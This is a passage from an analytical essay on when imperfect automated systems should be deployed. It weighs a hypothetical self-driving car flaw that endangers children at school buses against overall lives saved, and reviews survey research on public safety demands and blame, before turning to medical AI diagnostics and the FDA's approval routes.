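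If the flaw is unknown, nobody can tell that the children's risk has risen, and as far as anyone knows the launch is good for them too. Rüger thinks a moral theory shouldn't let ignorance make this much difference. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25. Flying glass would disfigure those 25 hostages, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists tell you to spare that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's prospects are then worth 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's test favours shooting at the weak box, though Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should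 change the answer.

The bus-riding children are likewise in as much danger before anyone finds the flaw as afterwards. Frick's partial answer, as Rüger reports it, is that ignorance is a justification only if there are good reasons not to spend more on finding out. A maker that could have simulated bus stops cheaply but didn't would not have that justification. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes weighing complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know, which would give the children the same complaint whether or not anyone had found the flaw. But a maker can't act on a risk it has no way to discover, so the proposal is more useful for judging a launch afterwards than for deciding whether to launch.

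In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James (2012) describes the wider dilemma. Most public policy becomes hard to justify if actual victims' complaints count, but contractualism starts to look like cost-benefit analysis if only expected outcomes count. Contractualism and cost-benefit analysis still differ in the school-bus example, where cost-benefit analysis favours launching everywhere over waiting and Frick's test doesn't. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen looks for a middle way that counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they live with.

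### Whether the right people survive

Kauppinen argues that when someone has to bear a danger, it should fall on those who knowingly created it. If three students race into the road without looking, a driver shouldn't swerve onto the footpath and endanger one pedestrian to spare them. But if three marathon runners have followed a misleading sign into traffic, they are as innocent as the pedestrian, and the driver should save the greater number. Kauppinen thinks near-future cars won't be able to tell recklessness from bad luck, so automation would save lives, but not necessarily "the right lives".

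Whether the victims are to blame could affect the comparison. Suppose 100 people die under human driving, 45 of them reckless drivers who kill only themselves, and 60 die under machine driving, all of them blameless. The machines would save 40 lives overall but kill 5 more innocent people. A net-benefit threshold based only on total deaths would not account for that increase.

Kauppinen accepts that the benefits might outweigh some injustice if such crashes are rare enough, so he doesn't conclude that the cars must wait. He suggests that people could take over the driving where there are many pedestrians. He also distinguishes being liable to harm from deserving it. A drunk driver's death is still a loss, and most people would want a policy that prevented it. His view supports giving somewhat more weight to innocent victims, but that applies equally to the innocent people human drivers kill.

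### A choice made in advance

It is arguably worse to accept deaths knowingly, with time to prevent them, than to cause one by accident. A driver who passes a stopped school bus may have made a mistake in a second or two, while engineers have months to think about the same behaviour. If they release the car knowing about the flaw, they know the behaviour will recur throughout the fleet. With 7.5 deaths expected in six months, the chance that no child dies is about 1 in 1,800.

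The contrast with human drivers only partly holds, because people choose to drink before driving, to speed and to look at their phones. Governments also accept deaths in advance, since they know roughly how many people will die when they license drivers or raise a speed limit.

Knowing that someone will die is also different from knowing who. American transport officials valued preventing a death at $9.4 million, but *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* notes that this doesn't entitle anyone to pay that sum and kill a person. The article suggests that a life should count for much more as its loss becomes more likely. Although a child's death somewhere in the region is almost certain, any particular child who rides the bus has only a 30 in a million chance per year of being killed by the flaw. By that measure, the victims are still statistical, like those of human drivers.

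Deliberateness mainly affects how much we blame the maker. The death is just as bad for the child and her family if a distracted driver causes it. A regulator who delayed the cars to spare the maker blame would be accepting 20 more deaths. Still, the maker has time to look for alternatives, so the argument strongly supports fixing the flaw or keeping the cars away from stopped buses, and much more weakly supports keeping the cars off the road entirely.

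If the flaw is unknown, nobody has chosen the deaths, and the argument applies only if the maker deliberately or carelessly failed to look for it. If the flaw can't be fixed, the maker chooses the whole system knowing that one part of it is bad. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. They may agree to train a car in a way that occasionally makes it veer into the larger of two groups, because training it for such emergencies would cause more deaths in ordinary driving. They would regret that behaviour, but they would not have violated their principle. Basl and Behrends don't endorse the principle, but their case shows that someone can knowingly release a flawed system out of concern for the people at risk.

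### Risk without consent

A child at a bus stop hasn't agreed to the risk from automated vehicles and may never ride in one. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts from the claim that everyone has a *prima facie* moral right not to be exposed to risk by other people, meaning a right that stronger considerations can override. He then looks for a rule about when they do, and revises it four times.

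| A person may be exposed to a risk only if | An immediate launch in the school-bus example |
|---|---|
| it brings a greater benefit to someone | Permitted, since it saves 20 lives overall |
| it brings a greater benefit to that person | Forbidden if the alternative is waiting, since the children are worse off |
| or it belongs to a system in which several people run the same risk and that person gains overall | Still forbidden, since adults don't share the risk at bus stops |
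| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | Depends on how much of the child's life one counts |
| that system is also fair | Hard to justify while a restricted launch is possible |

Hansson rejects the first rule because it lets a society endanger one person just to benefit another. The second is too strict, since it would let anyone stop other people from driving. Sharing risks solves that problem, because you accept the danger from my driving and I accept the danger from yours. The wider system also lets people exchange different kinds of risk, as when you live near a factory that makes things for me and I live near one that makes things for you. He adds a fairness requirement because a system could leave workers in dangerous jobs only slightly better off than having no system, while others took nearly all the benefits. He describes the final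 rule as preliminary.

Lack of consent can't be the whole objection, because children haven't consented to human drivers either. Hansson points out that if everyone affected had to agree, each of us could veto the others' cars and heating, and nobody could do anything. One reader of *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* (2019) proposed a more workable standard, that people who use public roads accept some risk but a company shouldn't increase it significantly without their permission. On that view, most people in the region have no complaint, because their risk falls, but the children's risk rises by 77 per cent, from 19.5 to 34.5 in a million a year.

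Whether the children gain from the system overall depends on the alternative. If the flaw is fixable and the maker launches now, a child's risk over the first year is the same as in a year of human driving, because six safer months offset six more dangerous ones. Every year after that, her risk is lower than it would be with human driving. But compared with a child whose region waited for the fix, she bears an extra risk of 7.5 in a million that later years never offset.

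If the flaw is unfixable, a child who rides school buses from age 5 to 18 runs an extra risk of death of 195 in a million over those years. Her risk as an adult is 5 in a million lower each year, which offsets the earlier risk by age 57. If she could expect to live to 80, the machines would reduce her total chance of dying on the road. But because a death in childhood takes away many more years of life, the extra early deaths among a million such children would remove about 13,400 years, while the later deaths avoided would save about 9,600. The launch would therefore lower each child's chance of dying on the road but also shorten her life expectancy, so even a lifetime view doesn't clearly justify it to these children.

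The size of the individual risk also matters. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. A repairman can stop it but has a 90 per cent chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so about 10 would die. Hansson thinks a rational person may still refuse to send the repairman. The bus-riding children face a much smaller risk than he does, since the launch adds only 15 in a million a year to their chance of death. Their complaint is real, but if nobody could fix the flaw, only a very strict view of rights would make it outweigh 40 deaths every year.

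Hansson says that the right of the person harmed should be overridden, not cancelled, which leaves room for duties to that person. Frick's approach has more difficulty explaining such duties. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that if a risk was justified by everyone's prospects, it's unclear why those who actually suffer should receive compensation. Yet most people would think the maker owed a great deal to a dead child's family, even if the launch had been the right decision.

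### The comparison with vaccines

Societies accept vaccines that seriously harm a few people who might have stayed well without them. The justification is strongest when nobody can predict who will be harmed and everyone vaccinated gets some protection. An automated vehicle that makes everyone safer meets the same conditions.

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, think the case for requiring automated vehicles could be even stronger than the case for compulsory vaccination. Some critics of vaccine mandates object that the state makes people accept a new kind of risk to avoid a larger one, and that it interferes with their bodies. A safer car reduces a risk that people already face, and nobody has to have an injection. As with vaccination, the benefits also grow as more people take part. The paper cites European Commission estimates that automation would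 save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if 10 per cent of vehicles were automated, 9,600 at 50 per cent and 21,700 at 90 per cent. That is an average of about 110 lives per percentage point at 10 per cent automation and about 240 at 90 per cent.

The comparison holds for an unknown flaw, but not once the maker knows that the flaw endangers children on school buses. A doctor who learned that a vaccine was dangerous for children with a particular gene would stop giving it to them but keep vaccinating everyone else. The equivalent for cars is to keep them away from school buses. If the flaw were unfixable and the cars couldn't avoid buses, a state that allowed the cars would in effect be giving the vaccine to those children to protect other people, which is the kind of policy Frick warns against in the example.

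### Risk transfer between groups

Cars can move risk from one group to another without any malfunction. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* describes a patent for a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car, moves closer to the small car because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, this would lead to slightly fewer crashes for truck drivers and slightly more for drivers of small cars. Cars that leave a longer gap behind heavy vehicles could have a similar effect. If poorer people tend to drive small, cheap cars, they would have more of the extra crashes.

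Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, has the same concern about makers who always favour their own passengers. In one case, a bus with 31 people on board swerves into the path of an automated car on a cliff road. If the car keeps going, there is a 90 per cent chance that the bus will go over the edge and everyone in it will die. If the car turns into the cliff wall, its only passenger has a 10 per cent chance of dying. A car built to protect its passenger above all else would keep going. Since the first owners are likely to be richer than average, such cars would shift danger onto people who can't afford one. Berkey thinks no firm should be the first to sell them, but that once one firm does, it is probably permissible for others to follow. A regulator could avoid that problem by applying the same rule to every firm at once.

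*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by a European expert group, recommended that automated vehicles should leave no category of road user worse off. The group also recommended reducing physical harm overall, which is listed first in *EU Commission Expert Group to advise on specific ethical issues* (Mladenović, 2021), a presentation by one of its members. A launch would therefore have to reduce total physical harm without making any category of road user worse off. That is stricter than Britain's draft principle, which rules out only disproportionate increases.

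The result depends on how regulators draw the categories. Suppose 2 million children live in the region of the school-bus example, including the 500,000 who ride buses. Human drivers would kill 24 of them a year, and so would the machines, because deaths among children who don't ride buses would fall by as much as deaths among bus riders would rise. The launch passes if the category is "children", who are no worse off as a group, but fails if it is "children who ride school buses". If regulators divided people finely enough, they would always find some group whose risk had gone up, such as the people at a particular street corner, so no new vehicle could pass.

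Regulators should therefore choose the categories before they see the results, using groups that already matter for other reasons, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people. They should also add a group when someone finds a specific danger to it. This approach would protect the bus-riding children from a flaw the maker knows about, but not from an unknown flaw until crash data revealed it. If the flaw couldn't be fixed, the rule would keep the cars out, and 40 more people would die each year. A strict rule against risk transfer is easiest to defend when the maker has another way to get most of the benefit.

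### When human driving resembles drunk driving

All of these arguments treat human driving as the innocent alternative. Bhargava and Berkey argue that it won't stay innocent once machines are safer. Two other philosophers, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, had made the claim in 2017, writing that a human driver would then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Bhargava and Berkey turn it into a full argument:

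1. If there are two equally available ways to do something, about as effective and costly as each other, it is wrong to choose the one that puts other people at significantly higher risk of death or injury.
2. Driving yourself will put others at significantly higher risk than riding in an automated vehicle.
3. The automated vehicle will get you where you want to go just as well.
4. So once automated vehicles are as easy to get and cost about the same, it will be wrong to drive yourself.

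Bhargava and Berkey's argument depends mostly on its opening premise, which they defend by comparison with drunk driving. They argue that driving drunk is wrong because it adds to other people's risk when the driver has a reasonable alternative, even if waiting or finding another driver is a nuisance. Riding in an automated vehicle would often be less of a nuisance than either. People who would miss the pleasure of driving could still drive on a racetrack, and nobody accepts the pleasure of drinking as an excuse for driving drunk. They think even a 5 or 10 per cent increase in the risk of death or serious injury is significant across a large population.

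If they are right, a death caused by a human driver could be morally worse, because the driver imposed a risk that was easy to avoid. A death caused by a machine would then need less justification, and giving it a weight above 1 would be a mistake.

Bhargava and Berkey set demanding conditions, though. They define an automated vehicle as one that never needs human attention, which today's driverless taxis don't achieve outside their operating conditions. Because many people couldn't afford to replace their cars, they oppose an immediate ban on human driving and favour ending sales of new human-driven cars. A driver also has to know that the machine is safer, which is hard to confirm when the improvement is small. An attentive, sober driver may crash less than a machine that is only safer than the average driver.

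Under this argument, drivers also aren't to blame for not using a safer car if a regulator has banned it, because they are doing the best they can. The avoidable risk then comes from the regulator's decision, which is another reason to doubt that a regulator who bans a safer car merely lets people die.

The opening premise also means that a maker must ship repaired software instead of flawed software if the two cost about the same. Until the repair is ready, the maker can still restrict the launch. Around stopped school buses, the machines kill 15 children a year and human drivers kill 5, so in that setting the machine is comparable to a drunk driver. The strongest argument against human driving is therefore also an argument against a maker leaving an avoidable flaw in its cars.

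If the flaw is unfixable and the cars can't avoid buses, no safer machine is available. Bhargava and Berkey's principle compares the total risk that each way of travelling imposes on other people, so it would favour the machines, with 60 deaths a year against 100. It doesn't address the increased risk to children who ride buses.

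## What people demand of machines and whom they blame

Members of the public often react as though a death caused by a machine were worse than one caused by a human driver, though philosophers disagree about whether it is. In experiments, people want machines to be safer than human drivers, blame them more for the same crash and are reluctant to ride in them. A person can have one of these reactions without the others, although commentators often treat them as a single prejudice. For example, a pedestrian might accept automated taxis in her city but never want to ride in one.

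### How much safer

The best-known figure is that machines must be four to five times as safe as human drivers. It comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which surveyed 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin. About half the respondents judged only human-driven cars, and the rest judged only automated ones. Each person rated a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers inferred the figure by comparing the two groups, without asking anyone how many times safer a machine should be. They fitted a curve to each group's answers and worked out which death rate a given share of the group would accept. That rate was four to five times lower for automated cars.

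In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans. The average ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, and for injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. The table compares the death rates that half of each group would accept with the actual rates.

| Road deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
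|---|---|---|
| Actual | 85 | 188 |
| Acceptable to half, human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Acceptable to half, automated cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The 2019 survey is also the source of a claim that automated cars would be broadly acceptable only if they were about a hundred times safer than today's traffic. Most of that demand applies to human drivers too. Half the Chinese respondents would accept human-driven cars only if they killed about one ninetieth as many people as they do now, and wanted automated cars to be about four times safer than that.

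Taken literally, these answers mean that respondents consider the traffic they travel in every day unacceptably risky. Liu, Wang and Vincent explain that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they need to get around. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to what people will tolerate from machines. The ratio between the two groups' answers is more informative, since both groups answered the same kind of question.

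Goodall found another problem with the absolute figures. The Tianjin respondents had read that American drivers kill 1.7 people per billion vehicle-kilometres, about a quarter of the true rate. When the survey measured deaths by distance, half the respondents wanted automated cars to kill 90 per cent fewer people than that figure, which would make the cars ten times safer. Compared with the true rate, the same answer means 98 per cent fewer deaths, or cars that are forty times safer.

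In the school-bus example, a fourfold or fivefold rule would allow machines only 20 to 25 deaths a year where human drivers cause 100. Even the repaired car, with 45, would stay off the road, and 55 more people would die each year than if it replaced human drivers. Waymo's cars, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, already exceed the injury ratio from both countries, though nobody can yet say the same about deaths.

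### The drivers people think they are

People may want such safe machines because they overrate their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested this in three studies. In the first, 1,745 Americans estimated what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 per cent. They also said how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half considered a car with a human driver and half an automated car. Only 11 per cent would ride in an automated car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver, the threshold that RAND's model supports.

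Most drivers can be better than average. If ten drivers in a hundred have 11 crashes each and the other 90 have one each, the average is two, and 90 per cent of drivers beat it. But the median respondent's claim to have 66 per cent fewer crashes than average is hard to believe. Even Goodall's model driver has only a third fewer crashes than drivers as a whole, and the median respondent claimed to crash about half as often as the model driver.

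Some respondents may have misread the question, so Shariff and colleagues asked 896 other Americans to rank themselves against the country's drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of drivers, although only half of all drivers can be above the median. In both studies, people who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more of the machine.

The third study suggests that overconfidence may not cause the demand, despite that correlation. Half of its 1,925 participants read an explanation of the better-than-average illusion that used driving as one of its examples. They then placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers on average, while the other half placed themselves at the 73rd. They also demanded less of human drivers, but the researchers detected no significant change in what they demanded of automated cars. Across the whole study, people wanted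 an automated car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent.

These questions were about which car people would ride in. Whether a regulator should allow the car is a different matter, because a very good driver might sensibly refuse to switch to a machine slightly better than average, yet be safer if everyone else switched. Goodall describes a survey in which Nees did ask about permission. The median participant, out of 504, wanted automated cars to rank 8.7 percentile points above their own driving before they were allowed on public streets. That is hard to turn into a rule, because drivers may misjudge their own skill. A driver who is really at the 40th percentile may think she is at the 70th and ask for a machine at the 90th. She might want a machine that is actually at the 90th, or one 20 points better than herself, which would be at the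 60th.

### Who gets the blame

Researchers measure blame by describing the same crash to two groups and changing only whether a person or a machine was driving. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) did this with 967 trial judges, nearly all American. In its first study, a taxi hit a woman who was crossing the road illegally and had glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the driver's eyes or the car's sensors. Judges who got the automated version also read that such cars had accident rates similar to those of human-driven ones.

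On average, the judges assigned 52 per cent of the fault to the automated taxi and 43 per cent to the human-driven one. The difference would matter in court, because in these states the woman could recover damages only if the taxi was at least half to blame. 67 per cent of judges assigned at least half the fault to the automated taxi, compared with 51 per cent for the human-driven one. The gap also depended on who the human driver was. Judges who read that the driver's name was Bonnie gave her 47 per cent of the fault, which was not significantly different from the machine's share.

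In the second study, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and the judges decided only how much to award for pain and suffering. The average was $330,000 for a crash caused by the machine and $256,000 for one caused by a person, although the median was $100,000 in both. Most of the difference came from the highest and lowest awards. For example, 13 per cent of the judges in the human-driver version awarded nothing, about twice the share in the machine version. Dislike of corporations can't explain either result, because the defendant was the same taxi company throughout.

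Other experiments found a similar pattern among members of the public. In *The Blame Game*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues gave 206 people 18 short descriptions of traffic incidents with either a human or a machine driver. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, participants blamed the machine more in five of the six kinds of incident. Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) describes experiments on partly automated cars, in which participants thought the victim should get more compensation if the automation had caused the crash.

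When a person and a machine share the driving and both make a mistake, people tend to blame the person more. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described a car heading for a pedestrian. One driver, either a person or a machine, was in charge and another could step in, but neither swerved. In the first of five studies, 786 Americans rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility out of 100. A machine in charge scored 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when the backup was a person. Overall, the human driver scored about 17 points more than the machine. The gap was only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, who read about the crash in a mock newspaper article.

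When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, and whether the driver was a person or a machine made little difference. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too easy on carmakers when a human was supposed to be supervising. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* adds to that worry. Its participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid.

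In seven experiments reported in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, 2,668 people judged a crash that injured a pedestrian. They held the passenger of a driverless taxi more responsible than the passenger of an ordinary taxi, though neither passenger controlled the car. General hostility to machines would not explain that result, or the lighter blame for machines that share the driving.

### Reluctance to ride

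Liu, Wang and Vincent also asked 273 South Korean students to imagine a taxi that was as safe as human drivers are on average. On a scale of 1 to 10, willingness to ride averaged 6.1 with a human driver and 4.6 without one. Acceptance of the risk was also lower without a driver, at 4.0 compared with 4.6. In the researchers' statistical analysis, lower trust accounted for the lower acceptance of risk, while fear accounted for most of the reluctance to ride.

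They then described an automated taxi five times as safe to another 120 young South Koreans. This group accepted its risk as readily as the earlier students had accepted the human driver's, and was almost as willing to ride, but reported more fear (5.4 compared with 3.5). The researchers take this as support for the four-to-five-fold ratio. The support is weak because nobody rated a taxi two or three times as safe, which people might have accepted just as readily.

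Hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car when these experiments took place. Batur and Pendyala report that about one in fourteen American adults had done so by early 2026, based on a national survey of 8,567 people. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5 per cent of 1,280 residents were recent users and that most doubted the cars' safety.

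Attitudes to automated cars have fluctuated as the cars have spread. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, found in 2025 that 13 per cent of drivers would trust one, up from 9 per cent a year earlier but below the 15 per cent of 2022, Kelley Blue Book reports. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Shariff and colleagues cite AAA figures showing that fear rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, after widely reported deaths. Fear in 2025 was therefore close to its level before those deaths.

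YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* finds Britons the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most respondents felt uncomfortable but tended to think the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. In *Poll*, Ardary (2026) reports that Texans supported the idea of automated vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. These polls measure comfort and support rather than the level of safety people require, so they don't show whether the ratio of four to five has changed.

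What people say about robotaxis also differs from what they do. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of the company worsened during 2026 while more of them considered using it. The two trends may come from different people, since some read about school buses while others learn that the service has reached their city. In AAA's 2025 survey, 53 per cent of drivers said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. But a company with a few thousand cars needs only a willing minority, and Waymo's waiting lists suggest that it has one. Few Americans have ridden in a robotaxi, but that is poor evidence of refusal because most live where no such service exists. Widespread reluctance would matter much more if automated cars took over most driving, as RAND's scenarios assume.

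### Error or reasonable caution

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, thinks the extra demand is a mistake that leads to deaths. Slotkin (2026), *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a December 2025 power cut that put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars asked remote staff for confirmation at some dark junctions, and when requests came faster than staff could answer, cars stopped in the road. Nobody was hurt, but the stoppage made the news. About 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers on an average day, and most of these deaths get no such attention. Slotkin argues that people compare machines with an idealised version of themselves, and that this slows the adoption of safer cars.

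He is right that a strict demand can lead to extra deaths, such as the 55 in the school-bus example. His explanation is weaker, because Shariff and colleagues made people more modest about their own driving without making them less demanding of machines. The San Francisco story is also not a clear case of a double standard, because many cars failed at once for the same reason. Human drivers rarely do that, and stalled cars can block ambulances. It's also uncertain how much public distrust has slowed Waymo so far, given how many people are waiting to ride.

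The opposing view is that people are reasonably cautious about risks that are new, imposed on them or outside their control. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that such risks worry people more than familiar ones they choose. Loss of control is a fair reason for a careful driver to keep driving her own car, but it can't explain the gap in the taxi experiments, because a passenger has no control over a human taxi driver either. A pedestrian also doesn't choose which kind of car comes down her street.

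Unfamiliarity is a better reason, because a person can doubt what the maker says. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the maker is wrong and the car is really twice as deadly as a human driver. If the maker claims a death rate that is a fraction *x* of the human one, the rate she should expect is

0.8*x* + 0.2 × 2,

which is below the human rate of 1 only if *x* is below 0.75. She therefore has good reason to refuse a car that is supposedly just as safe as a human driver, and to ask for a claimed reduction of more than 25 per cent. The same reasoning supports a fourfold demand only if she puts the chance of error at about 43 per cent. Doubt can justify some margin, but it has to be severe to justify the one in the surveys.

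The finding that lower trust explains lower acceptance of risk fits this account. So does a trend reported in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026). Americans became more comfortable with fully automated trains between 2019 and 2025 and less comfortable with robotaxis, so they don't object to all automation. Their most common worry about automated vehicles was malfunction, which is reasonable after several recalls. Because the cars in a fleet share their faults, people can also learn more from a crash caused by software than from one caused by a distracted driver, though they learn much less about another company's cars.

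Some of the results on blame are easier to defend than others. Judges could reasonably assign more fault to a taxi whose sensors fail in glare, because its maker had time to foresee the problem. But the victim's pain is the same whoever was driving, so the higher awards for pain and suffering look like a mistake. Rachlinski and Wistrich also describe a driving-simulator experiment in which another car clearly caused the crash. People who had been driving manually blamed the other car, while those using automation blamed their own. Blaming their own car is hard to defend as caution, and so is holding a robotaxi passenger responsible.

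People also particularly dislike being harmed by something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working to one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. If the harm is as bad as the disease, the preferred vaccine is better only when an unprotected person has less than a 1 per cent chance of catching the disease. Human drivers cause so many deaths that a similar preference about self-driving cars can easily lead to more deaths. Companies that promise near-perfect safety may make the reaction worse, which is one reason Shariff and colleagues suggest emphasising safety less when promoting the cars.

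Regulators can reduce reasonable doubt by requiring companies to publish their mileage and crashes and by having independent researchers check the figures. As the evidence improves, doubt should justify a smaller safety margin. Fear may last longer, since the young South Koreans still feared a taxi they believed to be five times as safe. People who are afraid can refuse to ride, but their fear alone is a poor reason to keep the taxi from everyone else.

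## The same choice in medicine and general-purpose AI

A machine that diagnoses illness can be more accurate than doctors on average and still make a dangerous mistake that its maker could have prevented. Imperfect AI is in some ways easier to judge in medicine than in driving, because wrong diagnoses are common enough to measure in small studies and regulators have weighed the benefits of imperfect devices for decades. General-purpose AI models, which write, program and give advice on almost anything, are harder to judge because nobody has settled which people to compare them with.

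### What a diagnostic score leaves out

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI models work together like a panel of doctors. The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

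The 36 per cent is a low baseline. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the number of hard cases as 304 and reports that physicians without textbooks or web searches scored only 22 per cent. It also cites TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals send such cases to specialists or teams. The study therefore can't establish that the system beats the people who would treat these patients. The emergency comparison is probably fairer because its illnesses are more ordinary.

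Even a fair average doesn't show which patients the machine gets wrong. If the machine misdiagnoses 20 of 100 emergency patients and doctors misdiagnose 53, the scores are 80 and 47 per cent, whichever patients those are. If the machine's 20 are all among the doctors' 53, nobody loses a correct diagnosis. If they are all among the 47 patients whom doctors diagnose correctly, 53 patients gain a correct diagnosis and 20 lose one. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, about 42 gain one and 9 lose one.

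The scores also count every mistake equally. Suppose 5 of the 100 patients have something that will kill them within a day unless a doctor treats it. A machine that misses 3 of those 5 can still score 80 per cent, while doctors who miss only 1 can score 47 per cent. The machine would then cause more deaths despite being more accurate overall, so it would fail the net-benefit threshold and not be used.

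Some groups may also do worse. If one patient in ten had trouble describing symptoms in English, the machine could be right for 50 per cent of these patients while doctors were right for 55 per cent. The machine would still be right for 80 per cent of patients overall if it were right for 83 per cent of everyone else. This would be a risk transfer, like the one to the children who ride school buses. Testing on the emergency cases does little to guard against this because they come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of visits to a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Microsoft is now working with the same hospital on a study of real patients.

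That study matters because, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. Researchers can find this out much faster than they can for cars. With the same limits on error as in the earlier formula for miles driven, a trial would need about two dozen patients in each group to detect a rise in accuracy from 47 to 80 per cent. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 2 to 1.6 per cent would take longer, because each group would need about 14,000 patients. A large hospital network could run a trial of that size before general release.

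The result might not apply for long, though. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), reports that much of the system's improvement came from the underlying models, and that it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If Microsoft replaces those models with newer ones, average performance will probably improve, but the new system may misdiagnose different patients.

### Doctor, doctor with AI, or no care

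A self-driving taxi replaces its driver, but a diagnostic system will often advise a doctor who makes the final decision. The pair can be more accurate than either alone if the doctor knows when to overrule the machine. Suppose again that their errors on the emergency cases are unrelated. Both are right in about 38 cases out of 100, and exactly one of them is right in 52. To beat the machine alone, the doctor has to pick the right answer in at least 82 per cent of those 52 cases. A doctor who guessed in those cases would bring the pair's accuracy to 64 per cent, above the doctor's own 47 but below the machine's 80.

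Requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis could therefore lead to more mistakes overall. It might still save lives if doctors are good at spotting fatal errors, and it gives the patient someone to question. But a maker shouldn't assume that supervision makes a known flaw harmless. A tired doctor who has seen the machine be right 50 times in a row may not check its next answer closely.

For some patients, the alternative to medical AI is no care. Suppose a health chatbot recommends the right course of action 60 per cent of the time, doctors do so 80 per cent of the time, and people deciding for themselves get it right 20 per cent of the time. The chatbot reduces mistakes as long as fewer than two thirds of its users would otherwise have seen a doctor. The same chatbot could help in a region with no clinic and do harm in a city where people use it to avoid waiting for a doctor. Its maker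 usually can't tell whether a particular user would otherwise have seen one.

A low standard for places without doctors also has a drawback. A government that accepts the chatbot as adequate care may stop trying to build clinics, and the chatbot's errors would keep harming the people who depend on it while richer patients saw doctors. This is a reason to count the deaths from having no care when deciding whether to allow the chatbot now, and to keep asking its maker to improve it.

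### Three rules for a flawed scan reader

An invented example shows how the main rules for medical AI differ. In one region, human readers miss 300 breast cancers a year on scans, and a new AI reader would miss 200. Forty of those 200 would be in women with breast implants, a group in which human readers miss only 10. The maker knows about the flaw and could correct it in six months by retraining the software.

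In the United States, the law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh a new kind of device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk before approving it. The FDA also considers what other tests or treatments are available. This standard is close to the net-benefit threshold, and the scan reader would probably meet it because it prevents 100 missed cancers a year overall. However, the FDA approves a device for stated uses, so it could exclude women with implants until the maker has retrained the software. It can also approve a plan for later changes in advance, which would let the maker release the retrained version without applying again.

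Most AI devices reach the American market by an easier route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This resembles GAMAB, except that the product is compared with an older device and may never be compared with a doctor. Small losses in accuracy can also build up. If each new device were 2 per cent less accurate than the last and the FDA failed to notice, the tenth in the chain would be 18 per cent less accurate than the original.

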